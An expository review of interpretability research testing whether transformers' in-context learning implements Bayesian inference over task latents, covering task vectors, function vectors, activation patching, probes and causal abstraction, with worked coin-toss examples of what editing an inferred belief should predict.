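# Editing inferred task latents in in-context learners as a test of implicit Bayesian inference

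## In-context learning, task vectors and the Bayesian account

In-context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, without any change to its weights (the numbers set during training). A model that receives the text "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Egypt →" will very probably continue with "Cairo". Two pairs are enough, without any instruction about capitals. If the pairs are instead "hot → cold, tall → short", the model produces opposites with the same weights.

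The rule behind the pairs is a task latent, an unobserved variable (such as a rule, a regression weight vector or a biased die) that generated the examples in the prompt. According to one account of in-context learning, the model in effect performs Bayesian inference about this variable, meaning that it predicts from a probability distribution over possible tasks and updates that distribution with each new example. Some experiments test this account by altering the model's internal representation of the inferred task and checking whether its predictions change as they would if the distribution had changed.

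### From prompt to prediction

Nearly all of these experiments use transformers, the architecture behind most current language models. A transformer processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It maintains a vector at each token's position in the sequence, with hundreds of entries in a small model and up to tens of thousands in a large one. The vector starts as a code for the token, and each layer of the model then adds to it in turn. Attention heads bring in information from earlier positions, while a multilayer perceptron, a small neural network, transforms what is already at the position. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) call the running sum the residual stream and describe it as a communication channel, since every layer reads from it and adds its result back.

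For the last token position, Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, write the work of one layer as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + m_\ell + \sum_j a_{\ell j}$$

where $h_\ell$ is the residual stream after layer $\ell$, $m_\ell$ is the perceptron's output and $a_{\ell j}$ is the output of attention head $j$. After the final layer the model turns the vector at the last position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

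The last token in the capitals prompt is an arrow, which carries no information about geography. Whatever the model has extracted about the task must therefore reach that position through attention heads and pass through the residual stream there before the model makes a prediction. This is why so many of the experiments edit the residual stream at the last token.

### The Bayesian account

The Bayesian account of in-context learning goes back to Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They start from the fact that text within a training document is coherent. An encyclopedia biography, for example, tends to run from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so knowing the type of document makes the next word much easier to predict. Xie and colleagues suppose that each document has a hidden concept that governs which tokens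 follow which (formally, it sets the transition probabilities of a hidden Markov model). A prompt that pairs Albert Einstein with "German" and Mahatma Gandhi with "Indian", then stops after Marie Curie, doesn't resemble a biography, but the same inference applies because its examples are evidence about the concept they share.

Write $C$ for the context, $z$ for a task and $y$ for the next token. A Bayesian predictor outputs

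$$p(y\mid C)=\sum_z p(y\mid z,C)\,p(z\mid C), \qquad p(z\mid C)=\frac{p(C\mid z)\,p(z)}{\sum_{z'}p(C\mid z')\,p(z')}.$$

The prior $p(z)$ is how common task $z$ was in training. The likelihood $p(C\mid z)$ is the probability of the context if $z$ generated it. Together they give the posterior over tasks, $p(z\mid C)$, which is the probability of each candidate task given the context so far. $p(y\mid z,C)$ is the prediction if the task is known to be $z$. The posterior predictive $p(y\mid C)$ is the average of the tasks' predictions, weighted by the posterior over tasks. For a continuous range of tasks, the sums become integrals.

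As a hypothetical example, suppose only two tasks exist, "name the capital" with prior 0.8 and "name the largest city" with prior 0.2. Where their answers differ, each task produces its own answer with probability 0.95 and the other task's answer with probability 0.05. The pairs France → Paris and Japan → Tokyo fit both tasks equally well, so the posterior stays at 0.8 and 0.2. If the prompt then asks about Turkey, the posterior predictive probability of Ankara is 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.77, and Istanbul gets the remaining 0.23. If the pair Australia → Canberra is added before the question, the odds favoring the capital task rise from 4:1 to 76:1, because that pair is 19 times as likely under the capital task. The probability of Ankara then rises to about 0.94.

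Xie and colleagues prove a condition under which more examples concentrate the posterior on the right concept. For each wrong concept, they consider the logarithm of the ratio between its likelihood and the right concept's, divided by the number of examples. If this converges to a negative number, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially as examples accumulate, and in the limit only the right concept contributes to the average. But prompts are unusual text. Biographies rarely jump from "German" to "Mahatma Gandhi", so every boundary between examples introduces an error unrelated to the task. The theorem therefore requires the information in each example that separates the right concept from the wrong ones to exceed the error from the boundaries. Longer examples help because they supply more evidence per boundary.

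Xie and colleagues then trained small transformers on synthetic text from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples in the prompt. In-context learning failed when the training text came from a single concept, when the transitions in that text were random, and when the prompt came from a concept absent from training. The account therefore describes task retrieval, or inferring which of the tasks seen in training applies to the prompt.

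Large models sometimes seem to do more than that. A Stanford AI Lab blog post on the framework reports that GPT-3 learned, almost perfectly, an artificial task that maps sports to animals and vegetables to sports. The post suggests that a concept might consist of several latent variables that a model could recombine, but leaves the question open. It also reports that, across 12 models, replacing the correct labels in the examples with random ones barely lowered accuracy. This fits the Bayesian account rather well. Ordinary supervised learning would fail with random labels, but a Bayesian predictor could still infer the task from the inputs, the set of possible labels and the format.

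The reason to expect Bayesian outputs applies beyond hidden Markov models. If training sequences are generated by picking a task and then sampling from it, the probability of the next token given the earlier ones is mathematically identical to the posterior predictive. The training loss is lowest when the model's outputs match those probabilities, so a fully trained model approximates the weighted average above. This result is from Ortega and colleagues (2019), and *Learning Universal Predictors* (2024) restates it. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) gives two conditions for it, that some setting of the network's weights represents the optimal predictor and that training finds it.

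### Matching the outputs and encoding the posterior

"In-context learning is Bayesian inference" can be a behavioural claim, that the model's outputs match the posterior predictive, or a representational claim, that an internal state encodes the posterior over tasks and the output depends on that state.

There is good evidence that small transformers trained on synthetic tasks make predictions close to those of exact Bayesian inference. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2024), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained transformers on linear regression problems whose weight vectors came from two clusters, one centred at 3 and the other at −3 on the first coordinate. The exact Bayesian answer for this task can be computed as a weighted average of the two clusters' estimates, with the weight shifting toward whichever cluster fits the prompt better. The transformer's errors almost exactly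 matched those of this mixture at every prompt length. They also fed the model extra inputs, solved for the regression weights that its answers implied, and found them nearly identical to the Bayesian ones. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025) reports that the gap between a transformer and the exact mixture generally shrinks with longer contexts and more pretraining.

The Bayesian account is less well supported for large language models. *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) notes that Xie and colleagues' result is not a theorem about arbitrary natural-language prompts. The true posterior for natural language is also unknown, so it is hard to check whether a model's predictions match it. Researchers can instead test properties that Bayesian prediction implies, such as exchangeability, which means that if the order of the data carries no information, shuffling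 the data should not change the prediction. *Position* (2026), which argues for explicit Bayesian belief states in systems of AI agents, cites tests in which language models violate this property, but cautions that such tests are sensitive to the choice of prompt. Even in Xie and colleagues' synthetic setting, reordering four examples changed accuracy by 10 to 40%.

Suppose the behavioural claim held perfectly anyway. Would the representational claim follow? It would not, and a die shows why. Let the die's six face probabilities be unknown, with every combination equally likely beforehand. After $n$ rolls, of which $n_a$ showed face $a$, the posterior predictive for $a$ is

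$$\frac{n_a+1}{n+6}.$$

After four sixes in ten rolls, the predicted probability of another six is (4 + 1)/(10 + 6) = 5/16. A network that counts faces and applies this formula matches the Bayesian predictor exactly, for any number of rolls, without representing the probability of any particular die. Training on a mixture of tasks constrains a network's outputs but not how it computes them. The statistician Susan Wei makes the same distinction in *Bayes-filtered transformers*, writing that a transformer pretrained on such mixtures is, in the idealised limit, Bayesian by construction "even though it never explicitly represents a posterior".

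The representational claim could still be true of particular networks. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) tested behavior and computational structure separately in networks trained on prediction and gambling tasks. The networks behaved like Bayes-optimal agents and also shared computational structure with them, in the sense that one system could approximately simulate the other. Yan, Yang and Zhong (2026) make a more exact claim in *Task Vector Geometry Underlies Dual Modes of Task Inference in Transformers*. They claim that subtracting a mean shared by all contexts and a term for the current token from the hidden state should leave a weighted average of vectors, one per training task, with each weight approximately equal to that task's posterior probability.

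### Why a probe cannot settle it

One test is to look for the posterior inside the model, usually with a probe, a separate classifier trained to predict some property from the model's activations (the numbers its components output on a given input). For example, one could collect residual-stream vectors from many prompts and train a probe to tell capital prompts from largest-city prompts. If the probe succeeds, the vectors contain information about the task, but Belinkov (2021) points out in *Probing Classifiers* that this is a correlation and doesn't show whether the model uses the information. Activations can contain information left over from earlier processing that no later component reads.

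Probe results are harder to interpret than usual when the target is a posterior. The posterior is a function of the context, so a sufficiently flexible probe can compute it from any state that preserves enough of the context. In the die-counting network, for example, the six counts determine the posterior completely, so such a probe would recover an accurate posterior even if the network never computed one.

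In practice, too, probes can decode information that a model does not use. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) found that probes could read the nesting depth from transformers trained on nested brackets, but deleting the directions the probes relied on had almost no effect on the models' behaviour. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found mismatches in both directions in vision transformers that count objects. Probes read the count accurately from final-layer activations that no longer influenced the answer, and poorly from middle-layer activations that did influence it. Probes do sometimes find information that a model uses, as an intervention by Giulianelli and colleagues (2018), described in Belinkov's review, showed. Adjusting activations along a probe's gradient improved a language model's performance on sentences designed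 to test subject–verb agreement.

### Activation patching and task vectors

An intervention changes the internal state and leaves the prompt alone, so any change in the output is an effect of the state. The standard form is activation patching, which replaces an activation in one run of a model with one from another run to see how the output changes. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) describes an example in which one saves an activation while the model processes "The Louvre is in", pastes it into a run on "The Colosseum is in", and checks whether probability moves from Rome to Paris. Because the two prompts differ only in the landmark, an effect identifies the components that deal with the landmark, not those that handle, say, English grammar.

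A task vector is an activation that encodes the task shown in the context, taken from the residual stream. Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, took such vectors from prompts full of examples, country–capital pairs among them, and patched them into runs that contained only a new query and an arrow, where the model then mostly performed the task. (Other work uses the same term for a difference between the weights of two models, which is a separate thing.)

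Patching a state from an informative run into an uninformative one tests whether the state is sufficient for the behaviour, while patching in the other direction tests whether it is necessary. A state can pass one test and fail the other. If either of two components is enough to produce the behaviour, corrupting one changes nothing because the other still produces it. If both are needed, restoring only one changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda note that language models contain backup heads, which partly compensate when an experimenter disables the usual ones. So a task vector that works in a prompt without examples can drive the output, but the model may rely on something else when the prompt contains examples.

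Patching one site at a time can also miss interactions between sites. In *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) show that two candidate mechanisms can give the same results for every single-site patch but different results when two sites change together. In one well-studied circuit in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, changing an upstream head altered a downstream head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. That result covers one pair of heads, and interactions could still be larger among the components that carry a task.

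Swapping one whole task for another is also a fairly coarse test of the Bayesian account. A model that encodes a full posterior over tasks and a model that encodes only the most likely task would both switch from giving capitals to giving opposites. Distinguishing them requires an edit that shifts the weight on each task only partway, and a calculation of how much the predictions should change as a result.

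## What editing a belief should do to a Bayesian predictor

Suppose someone picks one of two coins, each with probability 0.5, and tosses it repeatedly. Coin A lands heads with probability 0.8 and coin B with probability 0.3. A predictor sees the tosses but not which coin it is, so the coin is the task latent. The single number P(A) describes the posterior over tasks.

After heads, heads, tails, the likelihood is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.128 for coin A and 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.063 for coin B. P(A) is therefore 0.128/(0.128 + 0.063) = 0.67, and the predicted chance of heads is 0.67 × 0.8 + 0.33 × 0.3 = 0.635. Suppose an experimenter changes P(A) to 0.2 inside the predictor and leaves the three tosses as they were. If the predictor uses P(A) to make its predictions, its predicted chance of heads should fall to 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.4.

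*Learning Source Structure* (2026) uses a similar test from outside the network. It applies controlled interventions to the source of a transformer's data and compares the transformer's response with what the exact posterior predictive implies.

### Four predictions

The simplest prediction is proportion. If the experimenter sets the weight on each task $z$ to $w_z$, the output should be the tasks' own predictions, mixed in those proportions:

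$$p_{\text{edited}}(y\mid C)=\sum_z w_z\,p(y\mid z,C).$$

With P(A) at 0.2, the chance of heads is 0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.40. The chance of heads should rise linearly from 0.3 to 0.8 as P(A) goes from 0 to 1.

Additivity concerns how an edit combines with evidence. For two tasks and independent observations $x_i$, the logarithm of Bayes' rule is

$$\log\frac{P(A\mid C)}{P(B\mid C)}=\log\frac{P(A)}{P(B)}+\sum_i\log\frac{p(x_i\mid A)}{p(x_i\mid B)}.$$

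The left side is the log odds of coin A. Each head adds 0.98 to it (in natural logarithms) and each tail subtracts 1.25, regardless of the earlier flips. After heads, heads, tails, the log odds are 0.71. Editing P(A) to 0.2 lowers them to −1.39, a shift of −2.10. Starting with a prior of 0.11 on coin A instead of 0.5 would have the same effect. An intervention that acts on the prior should therefore shift the log odds by the same amount in every context. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues, 2026) makes this assumption in its model of steering vectors.

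The change in probability depends on the prompt, though. The same shift of −2.10 lowers the predicted chance of heads from 0.55 to 0.35 before any toss, but only from 0.80 to 0.79 after six heads in a row. Someone who looked only at probabilities might conclude that the edit works in some prompts and fails in others. It also matters whether an edit shifts the belief or sets it. After heads, heads, tails, shifting by −2.10 and setting P(A) to 0.2 have the same effect, but after six heads, setting P(A) to 0.2 lowers the predicted chance of heads to 0.40, compared with 0.79 for the shift.

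Updating is the prediction about what happens when more evidence arrives. Bayes' rule should treat the edited weights as its new starting point, so that after an observation $x$ the weight on task $z$ becomes

$$w'_z=\frac{w_z\,p(x\mid z,C)}{\sum_{z'}w_{z'}\,p(x\mid z',C)}.$$

The edited odds on coin A are 1:4. One more head multiplies them by 0.8/0.3, which gives 2:3, so P(A) is 0.4 and the predicted chance of heads is 0.50. A model that drops the edit and recomputes from all four tosses gets a P(A) of 0.84 and a predicted chance of heads of 0.72.

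To tell these two apart, the experimenter has to make the edit once and not repeat it at later positions. If the experimenter subtracts 2.10 again at the new position, even a model that recomputes everything arrives at 0.50. Setting P(A) to 0.2 again gives 0.40 whatever the model would have done. Yan and colleagues reset the task weights at every position, so their experiment bears on proportion but can't show updating.

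The last prediction, specificity, is that editing the weights leaves each task's own input-output rule untouched. Coin A should still land heads 80% of the time. An edit could also produce a prediction of 0.40 by leaving P(A) at 0.67 and changing coin A's chance of heads to 45%. Setting P(A) to 1 afterwards distinguishes the two cases, because the prediction is then 0.8 if coin A's rule is intact and 0.45 if it isn't. Changing P(A) can only move the prediction between 0.3 and 0.8, so an edit that moves it outside that range has changed something other than the weights.

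### Averaging probabilities and averaging logits

The proportionality claim applies to probabilities, but the last step of a transformer works on logits, which are unnormalized scores, one per token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Averaging two tasks' logits therefore doesn't give the same result as averaging their probabilities.

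Suppose one task gives three outcomes the probabilities (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) and another gives them (0.01, 0.98, 0.01). With equal weight on each task, the true mixture is (0.495, 0.495, 0.01). Averaging the logits instead amounts to taking the geometric mean of the probabilities and rescaling. The geometric mean is √(0.98 × 0.01) = 0.099 for each of the first two outcomes and 0.01 for the third. These sum to 0.208, so the third outcome's rescaled probability is 0.01/0.208 = 0.048, almost five times its probability under either task. This happens because the geometric mean is far below the ordinary average when the tasks give an outcome very different probabilities, so rescaling shifts probability toward outcomes that have similar probabilities under both.

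The map from the final residual stream to the logits is linear, apart from a normalization step. If an experimenter blends two task vectors near the end of the network, the logits will therefore blend too, and the output will look like a compromise between the tasks even if the model isn't doing Bayesian inference. To turn a blended vector into the true mixture, the layers after the edit have to compute a nonlinear function. Yan and colleagues prove that, under certain structural conditions, there are weights with which two further transformer blocks and a suitable final map to logits turn a posterior-weighted average of task vectors into approximately the right mixture. They don't prove that training finds these weights.

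The coins are a poor test of whether a predictor averages probabilities or logits, because with P(A) at 0.2 the two methods give 0.400 and 0.401. An experiment needs tasks that make sharp, conflicting predictions, preferably with outcomes that neither task favors.

### Why updating is awkward in a transformer

A textbook Bayesian predictor updates its belief recursively. It multiplies the old belief by the likelihood of the new observation, rescales the result, and can then discard the observation. An edit to the belief carries forward into later beliefs and predictions because the predictor stores nothing else.

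A transformer keeps the tokens and rebuilds its state layer by layer at each position, so the finished belief at one position is not an input to the next. If an experimenter edits the residual stream at layer 10 of position 3, the edit can affect position 4 only through attention heads above layer 10 that read from position 3. The lower layers at position 4 still gather evidence from the original tokens, which point to coin A. The output might be 0.72, 0.50, or somewhere in between, depending on how much the upper layers rely on each source. An edit made after the last attention layer can't affect later positions.

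Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues (2025), in *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations*, worked out what attention does instead. They trained small transformers on sequences from a hidden Markov model, a process that moves at random among hidden states and emits tokens with probabilities that depend on the state. In a model with one layer, attention approximately computed

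$$P(S_d)+\sum_{s=1}^{d}\big[P(S_d\mid z_s)-P(S_d)\big],$$

where $S_d$ is the hidden state at position $d$ and $z_s$ is the token at position $s$. Each earlier token contributes its own correction to the starting belief, and the corrections take no account of one another.

For the coins, this formula adds 0.227 to P(A) for every head and subtracts 0.278 for every tail. After heads, heads, tails it gives 0.68, very near the exact 0.67. After three heads it gives 1.18, which is too large to be a probability. In the trained transformers, the perceptron after the attention layer corrected the sum so that it closely matched the exact beliefs. But a one-layer model has no attention after that perceptron, so no later position can read the corrected belief, and editing it would change only one prediction.

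A model can fail the updating test and still compute something very close to the posterior at every position. A failure counts against the idea that the model stores and revises a running belief, but not against the other predictions. A success would be harder to explain without such a belief, at least if the experimenter edited only once.

### Rival explanations

Suppose an edit does produce 0.40. Several mechanisms that involve no posterior over tasks could be responsible.

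One is hard selection, in which the model picks the most likely task and predicts as if it were certain. After the edit it would pick coin B and predict 0.30, and it would do the same after one more head, since P(A) would still be only 0.4. In a single prompt, 0.30 is easy to distinguish from the Bayesian prediction of 0.40, but hard selection is much harder to detect in an average over prompts. If the edit leads the model to select coin A in a fifth of the prompts and coin B in the rest, the average prediction is exactly 0.40. An experimenter therefore has to compare the prediction for each prompt with both that prompt's own target and the hard-selection answer, as Yan and colleagues do.

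A direct push on the output logits is harder to rule out as an explanation. Lowering the logit for heads by 0.96, relative to tails, turns 0.635 into 0.40 without changing any belief about the coins. If the experimenter applies the same push after the next head, the prediction goes from 0.72 to 0.50, which matches Bayesian updating to two decimals. The two explanations give different results in other contexts. After six heads, the push gives 0.60 and a shift of the prior gives 0.79. A strong enough push can also take the prediction well below 0.3, which a shift of the prior cannot do.

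The layer of the edit also matters, because an edit in the late layers is quite likely to be an edit of the answer itself. In a six-layer transformer trained on Markov chains, Yan and colleagues measured how much of the variation in the residual stream the model's output logits explain beyond what the task and the current token explain. The share was about 0.05 in the first two layers and 0.86 in the last. The corresponding share for the task label peaked at about 0.7 in the middle layers.

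The model might also match the frequencies in its examples, a case of learning from context statistics. It would keep a running share of heads and use that as its prediction, so setting the share to 0.40 would make it predict 0.40. If the model treats this as 1.2 heads in three tosses, one more head makes 2.2 in four and raises the prediction to 0.55. Without any edit, a long run of heads would move its prediction toward 1, while a prediction that mixes the two coins can never exceed 0.8. Frequency matching differs from Bayesian inference here only because there are two known coins. If every possible bias were equally likely beforehand, a slightly smoothed count would give the exact Bayesian answer, as it did for the die.

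The table gives the predicted chance of heads under each of these mechanisms.

| Effect of the edit | Right after the edit | After one more head |
|---|---|---|
| P(A) becomes 0.2, and the model updates it | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| P(A) becomes 0.2, and the model then recomputes from the tokens | 0.40 | 0.72 |
| The model selects coin B | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| The stored share of heads becomes 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
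| Coin A's chance of heads becomes 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| The logit for heads drops by 0.96 at both positions | 0.40 | 0.50 |

One more rival needs examples with inputs and outputs, so the coins can't illustrate it. The model might form no task variable at all and instead compare the query with the stored examples, copying the outputs of those that resemble it:

$$p(y\mid x,C)=\frac{\sum_i k(x,x_i)\,\mathbf{1}[y_i=y]}{\sum_i k(x,x_i)}.$$

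Here $k(x,x_i)$ measures the similarity between the query and the input of example $i$, and $\mathbf{1}[y_i=y]$ is 1 if that example's output is $y$ and 0 otherwise. Attention heads are well suited to this computation, but on its own it can only repeat outputs that are already in the prompt. Given France → Paris and Japan → Tokyo, it could never produce Ankara for Turkey. It also cannot explain why Hendel, Geva and Globerson's task vectors worked in prompts that contained no examples to compare with the query. Models could still use it on classification prompts, where a few labels recur, or combine it with some inference about the task.

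### Causal abstraction

*Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) provides the usual formal standard for claims that a network implements some algorithm. It defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a mechanism, which is a function that computes the variable's value from the others. The network is the low-level model, with activations as its variables, and the algorithm is the high-level model. In the coin example, the tosses determine P(A), and P(A) determines the predicted chance of heads.

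An alignment gives each high-level variable its own group of low-level variables and a function that translates the group's activations into a value such as "P(A) = 0.2". It can leave some activations unassigned. The algorithm is an abstraction of the network if intervening on the network and then translating the resulting state into the algorithm's terms always gives the same result as translating the intervention first and applying it to the algorithm. Geiger and colleagues' theory covers only deterministic models, but it can still be used here because a posterior is a deterministic function of the context. Interventions on the algorithm are specific by definition, since intervening on one high-level variable replaces its mechanism with a constant and leaves every other mechanism in place.

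The main tool is the interchange intervention, which is activation patching from a source input into a base input. Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task in which the input is two pairs of shapes and the answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. In the base input (triangle, triangle; triangle, square), the first pair matches and the second doesn't, so the answer is "false". In the source input, the first pair is a square and a triangle. Copying only the "first pair matches" variable from source to base should change the answer to "true", since now neither pair matches. Geiger and colleagues built a small network by hand that passes every such test, including those that copy both variables from different sources.

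The equivalent swap for the coins uses heads, heads, tails as the base and tails, tails, heads as the source. P(A) is 0.18 in the source, so after the swap the network should predict 0.39. Swapping has an advantage over setting P(A) by hand because it only inserts values that the network produces on some input. A hand-made state may be one that the network never reaches, in which case its output might not mean much. However, the swapped activations also carry whatever else the source left in them, possibly including the share of heads.

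For algorithms with discrete outputs, the usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the proportion of swaps in which the network and the algorithm give the same output. Probabilities never match exactly, so a test of Bayesian inference needs a graded score that measures how far apart the two outputs are. The experimenter chooses the distance measure, the distribution of interventions to sample from, and a summary statistic such as the mean. Each choice can make a hypothesis look more accurate than it is. For example, if most of the sampled edits set P(A) near 0 or 1, hard selection would score nearly as well as the true mixture.

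Mohammadpour and Franke (2026), in *Small transformers track Bayesian evidence for latent common causes*, apply this standard to a belief. They trained 45 transformers of about 4,000 parameters each on shuffled triplets of tokens. One token in each triplet, the parent, is positive or negative at random, and the other two, its children, each copy its value with probability $p$, which is 0.7, 0.8 or 0.9 depending on the context. After seeing one child, a Bayesian predictor has a belief about the parent, and that belief determines its predictions for both remaining tokens. If it believes the parent is positive with probability $q$, it should predict that the other child is positive with probability $pq+(1-p)(1-q)$. At $p=0.8$, raising $q$ from 0.5 to 0.9 should move this prediction from 0.5 to 0.74.

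They found a direction in the residual stream that encoded which way the evidence pointed, added multiples of it, and measured both predictions. Across the whole range of edits, the two predictions changed together as Bayes' rule requires, with the smallest error where the children copied the parent most reliably. An edit that affected only one output would not produce this joint change, so measuring both predictions is a much better test than measuring either alone.

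Additivity held less well in the same models. The direction encoded only the sign of the evidence, and the number of children seen so far entered later, through the normalization step before the output. An edit of fixed size therefore shifted the log odds of the parent more after two children than after one, whereas a change of prior would have shifted them equally. The edited variable behaves like a belief about the parent, but adding to it is not equivalent to changing the prior.

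### Scoring an edit against an exact target

Hidden Markov models are popular for these tests because experimenters can compute the correct posterior over hidden states (the belief state) for every context, and the correct prediction for any belief they might insert. In *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) used probes to show that transformers trained on such sequences represent the belief state linearly, even where the set of possible beliefs forms a fractal. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) studies one of their trained networks, points out that nobody had tested the recovered directions causally, and finds that probes fitted without regularization (a penalty on large weights) favor directions that are unfaithful under intervention. An edit can therefore fail even in a perfectly Bayesian model if the experimenter edits along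 the wrong direction.

The target must also match the position of the edit. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (2026) distinguishes the distribution for the token that the current hidden state emits from the distribution for the token after it, by which time the state may have changed. Suppose someone swaps the coins with probability 0.1 after each toss. Before the predictor receives the first result, setting P(A) to 1 for the coming toss should give a 0.8 chance of heads on that toss and a 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.75 chance on the next. Scoring the coming toss against 0.75 would count a correct response as an error.

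A small distance from the target also means little without a baseline. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026), which studies transformers trained on the behavior of interacting agents, replaces the model's belief about one agent with the belief from a different sequence. It then measures the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between the model's output and the Bayesian prediction for the altered beliefs. It reports the same divergence for the unedited model, for an edit that has no effect, and for an unrelated sequence. If the old and new beliefs imply similar predictions, the unedited model will also be close to the target, so a small divergence after the edit shows very little.

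*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context* (2026) runs the same kind of test on a pretrained language model, Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3.5-9B, using prompts made of tokens from a hidden Markov model. It replaces the part of the activations that encodes the belief state at varying numbers of positions. The model's predictions then typically matched the inserted belief better than the one its actual context implied, and a control with random beliefs produced no such shift.

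## Replacing the task vector in a language model

The true posterior for natural language is unknown, so the first interventions on large language models had no exact target. They tested the coarser question of whether a single vector can replace all the examples in a prompt.

### One vector in place of the examples

Hendel and colleagues framed in-context learning as two steps. A learning step $\mathcal{A}$ turns the examples $S$ into a vector $\theta$, and an application step $f$ uses that vector to answer the query $x$:

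$$T([S,x])=f(x;\theta),\qquad \theta=\mathcal{A}(S),$$

where $T$ is the model's ordinary output. Nothing in a transformer guarantees such a split. Every layer at the final arrow can attend to both the examples and the query, so a model could keep comparing the query with individual examples right up to the last layer and never form a summary.

The experiment therefore used two runs. The first prompt contained examples of a task followed by a dummy query, such as "Plum", and Hendel and colleagues saved the residual stream at the final arrow after layer $L$. This vector can't contain the answer to the real query, because it wasn't in the prompt. The second prompt contained only the real query and an arrow. They overwrote the residual stream at that arrow with the saved vector, also after layer $L$, and the remaining layers computed an answer with no examples to attend to.

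They tried this on 18 tasks with one-token answers, including translation, verb forms, letter manipulation and factual knowledge, in seven models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters. The best layer for the patch, chosen on separate data, was at a similar intermediate depth in every model. With the vector, the models kept 80 to 90% of the accuracy they had with examples. They reached only 10 to 20% without examples or the vector.

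Results varied a lot between tasks. LLaMA 13B's accuracy at naming capitals was 0.84 with the vector, 0.86 with examples and 0.17 with neither. Pythia 2.8B's accuracy at translating English to Spanish was 0.26 with the vector and 0.76 with examples. GPT-J did better with the vector than with examples at giving the next letter of the alphabet (1.00 against 0.86). A few tasks were poor tests because a model could do them without the vector or examples, as when LLaMA 30B returned the first item of a list 96% of the time.

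In an ordinary prompt, later layers can still attend to the examples. To test whether this matters, Hendel and colleagues gave the model examples of one task and patched in the vector for another. With past-tense examples and a vector for the "-ing" form, the model produced the "-ing" form 95% of the time. With next-letter examples and an uppercase vector, it produced the uppercase letter 77% of the time. On the Bayesian account, the patch puts nearly all the posterior probability on the second task, so the model should give that task's answer, which it mostly did.

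The remaining 23% is harder to interpret. Later layers might gather evidence from the examples again and partly undo the edit, like a coin predictor that recomputes its belief from the tosses. But the uppercase vector's accuracy in prompts without examples ranged from 0.60 to 1.00 across the seven models, so 77% may just be how well that vector works. Separating failures that answer the first task from other errors would help distinguish these explanations, but the reported scores count only answers to the second task.

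### The heads that carry the task

Todd and colleagues began with a similar edit. They averaged the last-token state over many antonym prompts and added the average to a bare query at layer 12 of GPT-J. The model then produced the antonym 24.3% of the time. To find which part of the state caused this, they examined the attention heads, because only these bring information from the examples to the last token.

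For head $j$ in layer $\ell$, they averaged the output at the last token over a set $P_t$ of prompts that demonstrate task $t$:

$$\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}=\frac{1}{|P_t|}\sum_{p\in P_t}a_{\ell j}(p).$$

They then shuffled the answers among the examples, so that the pairs no longer demonstrated the task. In a run on such a shuffled prompt $\tilde p$, they replaced the head's output with its average and measured how much the probability of the correct answer $y$ rose:

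$$\mathrm{CIE}(a_{\ell j}\mid\tilde p)=f(\tilde p\mid a_{\ell j}:=\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j})[y]-f(\tilde p)[y].$$

This is the head's causal indirect effect, and its average over all tasks and shuffled prompts is the head's score. In GPT-J, which has 448 heads, Todd and colleagues kept the ten with the highest scores. Most of these are in the early-middle layers and attend mainly to the outputs of the examples. If $\mathcal{H}$ is the set of selected heads, the function vector for task $t$ is the sum of their average outputs:

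$$v_t=\sum_{(\ell,j)\in\mathcal{H}}\bar a^{\,t}_{\ell j}.$$

The same heads are used for every task, and only their outputs differ. Averaging over prompts removes information specific to each prompt, including how strongly its examples supported the task. *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) therefore computes a separate function vector for each prompt.

Todd and colleagues added the function vector to the residual stream at the last token, about a third of the way through the model. The table gives the average accuracy (%) over six tasks, counting only queries the model answered correctly when given ten proper examples.

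| Model | No examples | No examples, with vector | Shuffled examples | Shuffled examples, with vector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 39.1 | 90.8 |
| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 32.5 | 90.7 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 52.3 | 96.5 |

Adding GPT-J's average last-token state instead gave 9.5% accuracy without examples and 79.5% with shuffled ones, so adding the output of the ten heads makes the model perform the task more effectively than adding the whole state.

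This edit adds a vector to the state instead of overwriting it, so it should shift the model's belief rather than replace it. The table can't show whether the log odds shift by the same amount in every prompt, because accuracy depends only on which answer the model ranks highest.

Two results suggest that the vector does more than make certain output words more likely. First, its effect fell sharply when Todd and colleagues added it in late layers, where directly raising the logits should still work. Second, they decoded each function vector into probabilities for output tokens and built a new vector that matched the original on the top 100 tokens. For antonyms, the rebuilt vector reached only 4.8% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for the original. For capitals, however, it still reached 58.1%, compared with 83.2%. Many of the capital vector's top tokens are city names, so promoting those names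 may account for much of its effect.

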